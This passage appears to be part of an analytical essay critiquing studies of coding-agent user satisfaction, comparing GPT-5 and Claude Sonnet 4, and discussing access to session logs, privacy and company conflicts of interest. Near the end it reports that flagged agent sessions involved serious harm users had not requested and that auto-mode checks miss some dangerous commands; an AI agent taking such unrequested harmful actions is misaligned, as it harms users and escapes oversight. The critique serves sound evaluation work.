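| From Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
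| Changing when the agent summarises earlier work | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the design around it, that showing a plan helps a little, and that summarising earlier can save money without lowering user satisfaction. The last conclusion is weak because the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of changing the model.

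PULSE's intervals were about 40% narrower on average, which is why two more of the results count as reliable. That is a suspiciously large improvement. When the researchers tested the model on sessions it had not learned from, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings. In theory, the width of the interval compared with using ratings alone is

√(1 − r² × N / (N + n))

where r is that correlation. With 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, the result is 0.96, so the intervals should be only about 4% narrower. A 40% improvement would need a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have predicted the ratings it had learned from much better than new ones, which would make the intervals too narrow. The drop in satisfaction with GPT-5 is the safest result, because the ratings alone also support it.

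GPT-5 also provides the sharpest contrast with benchmarks. It beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven that the researchers examined, but users rated it lower on four of the seven matching kinds of task:

| Task | Change in user ratings with GPT-5 | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fix automatic build and test failures | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fix problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
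| Test code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fix vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research on the web | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Write code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

The paper describes the two sets of results as negatively correlated, but the figures in this table have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. With only seven tasks, neither correlation is strong evidence of a relationship. Some comparisons may rest on as few as 35 ratings, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The large reversal for writing code from scratch is more interesting, because a benchmark gives the agent complete instructions, whereas users often work out what they want as they go.

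The session records don't make clear why people preferred Claude Sonnet 4. Users sent about 30% fewer messages with GPT-5 and added the agent's code to a shared project less often. The researchers suggest that people gave up sooner. But the records also contained fewer signs that GPT-5 had misunderstood the user or left work unfinished, so some people may have sent fewer messages because they had less to correct. However, the software looked for those faults in the users' messages, and people who leave early have less chance to complain. Without the ratings, a company could have mistaken the shorter conversations for a success.

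Satisfaction is also different from trust. People rate an agent as soon as it stops, before they have had much chance to find hidden defects, and someone may give five stars to an agent they would never trust with a credit card.

### Who can see the records

The company that makes an agent usually has the most complete records, but even it sees only part of what happens. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it can't reliably link separate requests into sessions when another company builds an agent on its models. If that agent books travel, Anthropic might see a request to compare hotels, and the travel company might see the final booking. Neither would know whether the traveller had checked the hotel's own website.

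Outside researchers mostly depend on what people publish. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Baumann et al., 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from public code projects. The sessions came from 589 users who had chosen to install a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own project. Sessions in which someone abandoned the agent's work entirely usually never became public, so the data probably make agents look more successful than they are.

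Public logs are still a useful check on company figures. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite: the agent asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The users were different, and the two studies may not have counted questions in the same way. In the public logs, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, so counting only interruptions misses most disagreement. The 46% figure is approximate because a language model classified the prompts, and it agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was a complaint in only 79 of 100 test cases.

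Privacy limits how far anyone can check such classifications. A session may contain passwords, medical files or a company's unpublished code. Baumann and colleagues used software to remove names, email addresses and login details before releasing the sessions they collected. In Anthropic's study, Claude classifies the sessions, and the researchers can't read them. They see only groups above a minimum size. This protects individuals but prevents the researchers from checking by hand whether Claude classified a customer's session correctly.

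Analysis by software can still reveal a lot about people. In its follow-up study, Anthropic inferred people's occupations in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names, vocabulary, and legal or clinical documents. A lawyer may be happy for an agent to read a folder of contracts but not expect the company to infer their profession.

Companies that study their own products also have an interest in the results. Anthropic concluded from its February study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, a rule that would make its product slower to use. That advice may be sound, given how carelessly people approve prompts, but a rise in interruptions is weak support for it. In the same study, Anthropic also treats a fall in interventions among its own staff, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, as a good sign. The figures cover different people and different units, so they don't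 contradict each other. But if the company interprets both increases and decreases in interventions favorably, it needs to decide in advance what result would be unfavorable.

Which sessions a company compares also matters. To support the new default, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own settings, so tasks may have differed between the two groups, and the rates apply only to flagged sessions, not to all sessions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval but pointed out that it still misses some dangerous commands.

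OpenHands also had an interest in PULSE, since several of the researchers worked there. The researchers promised to release their code and an anonymised list of each session's features, but not the users' code. Others could repeat the statistics and test whether the intervals are too narrow, but they couldn't check whether the software had correctly identified an unhappy user or a misunderstood request.
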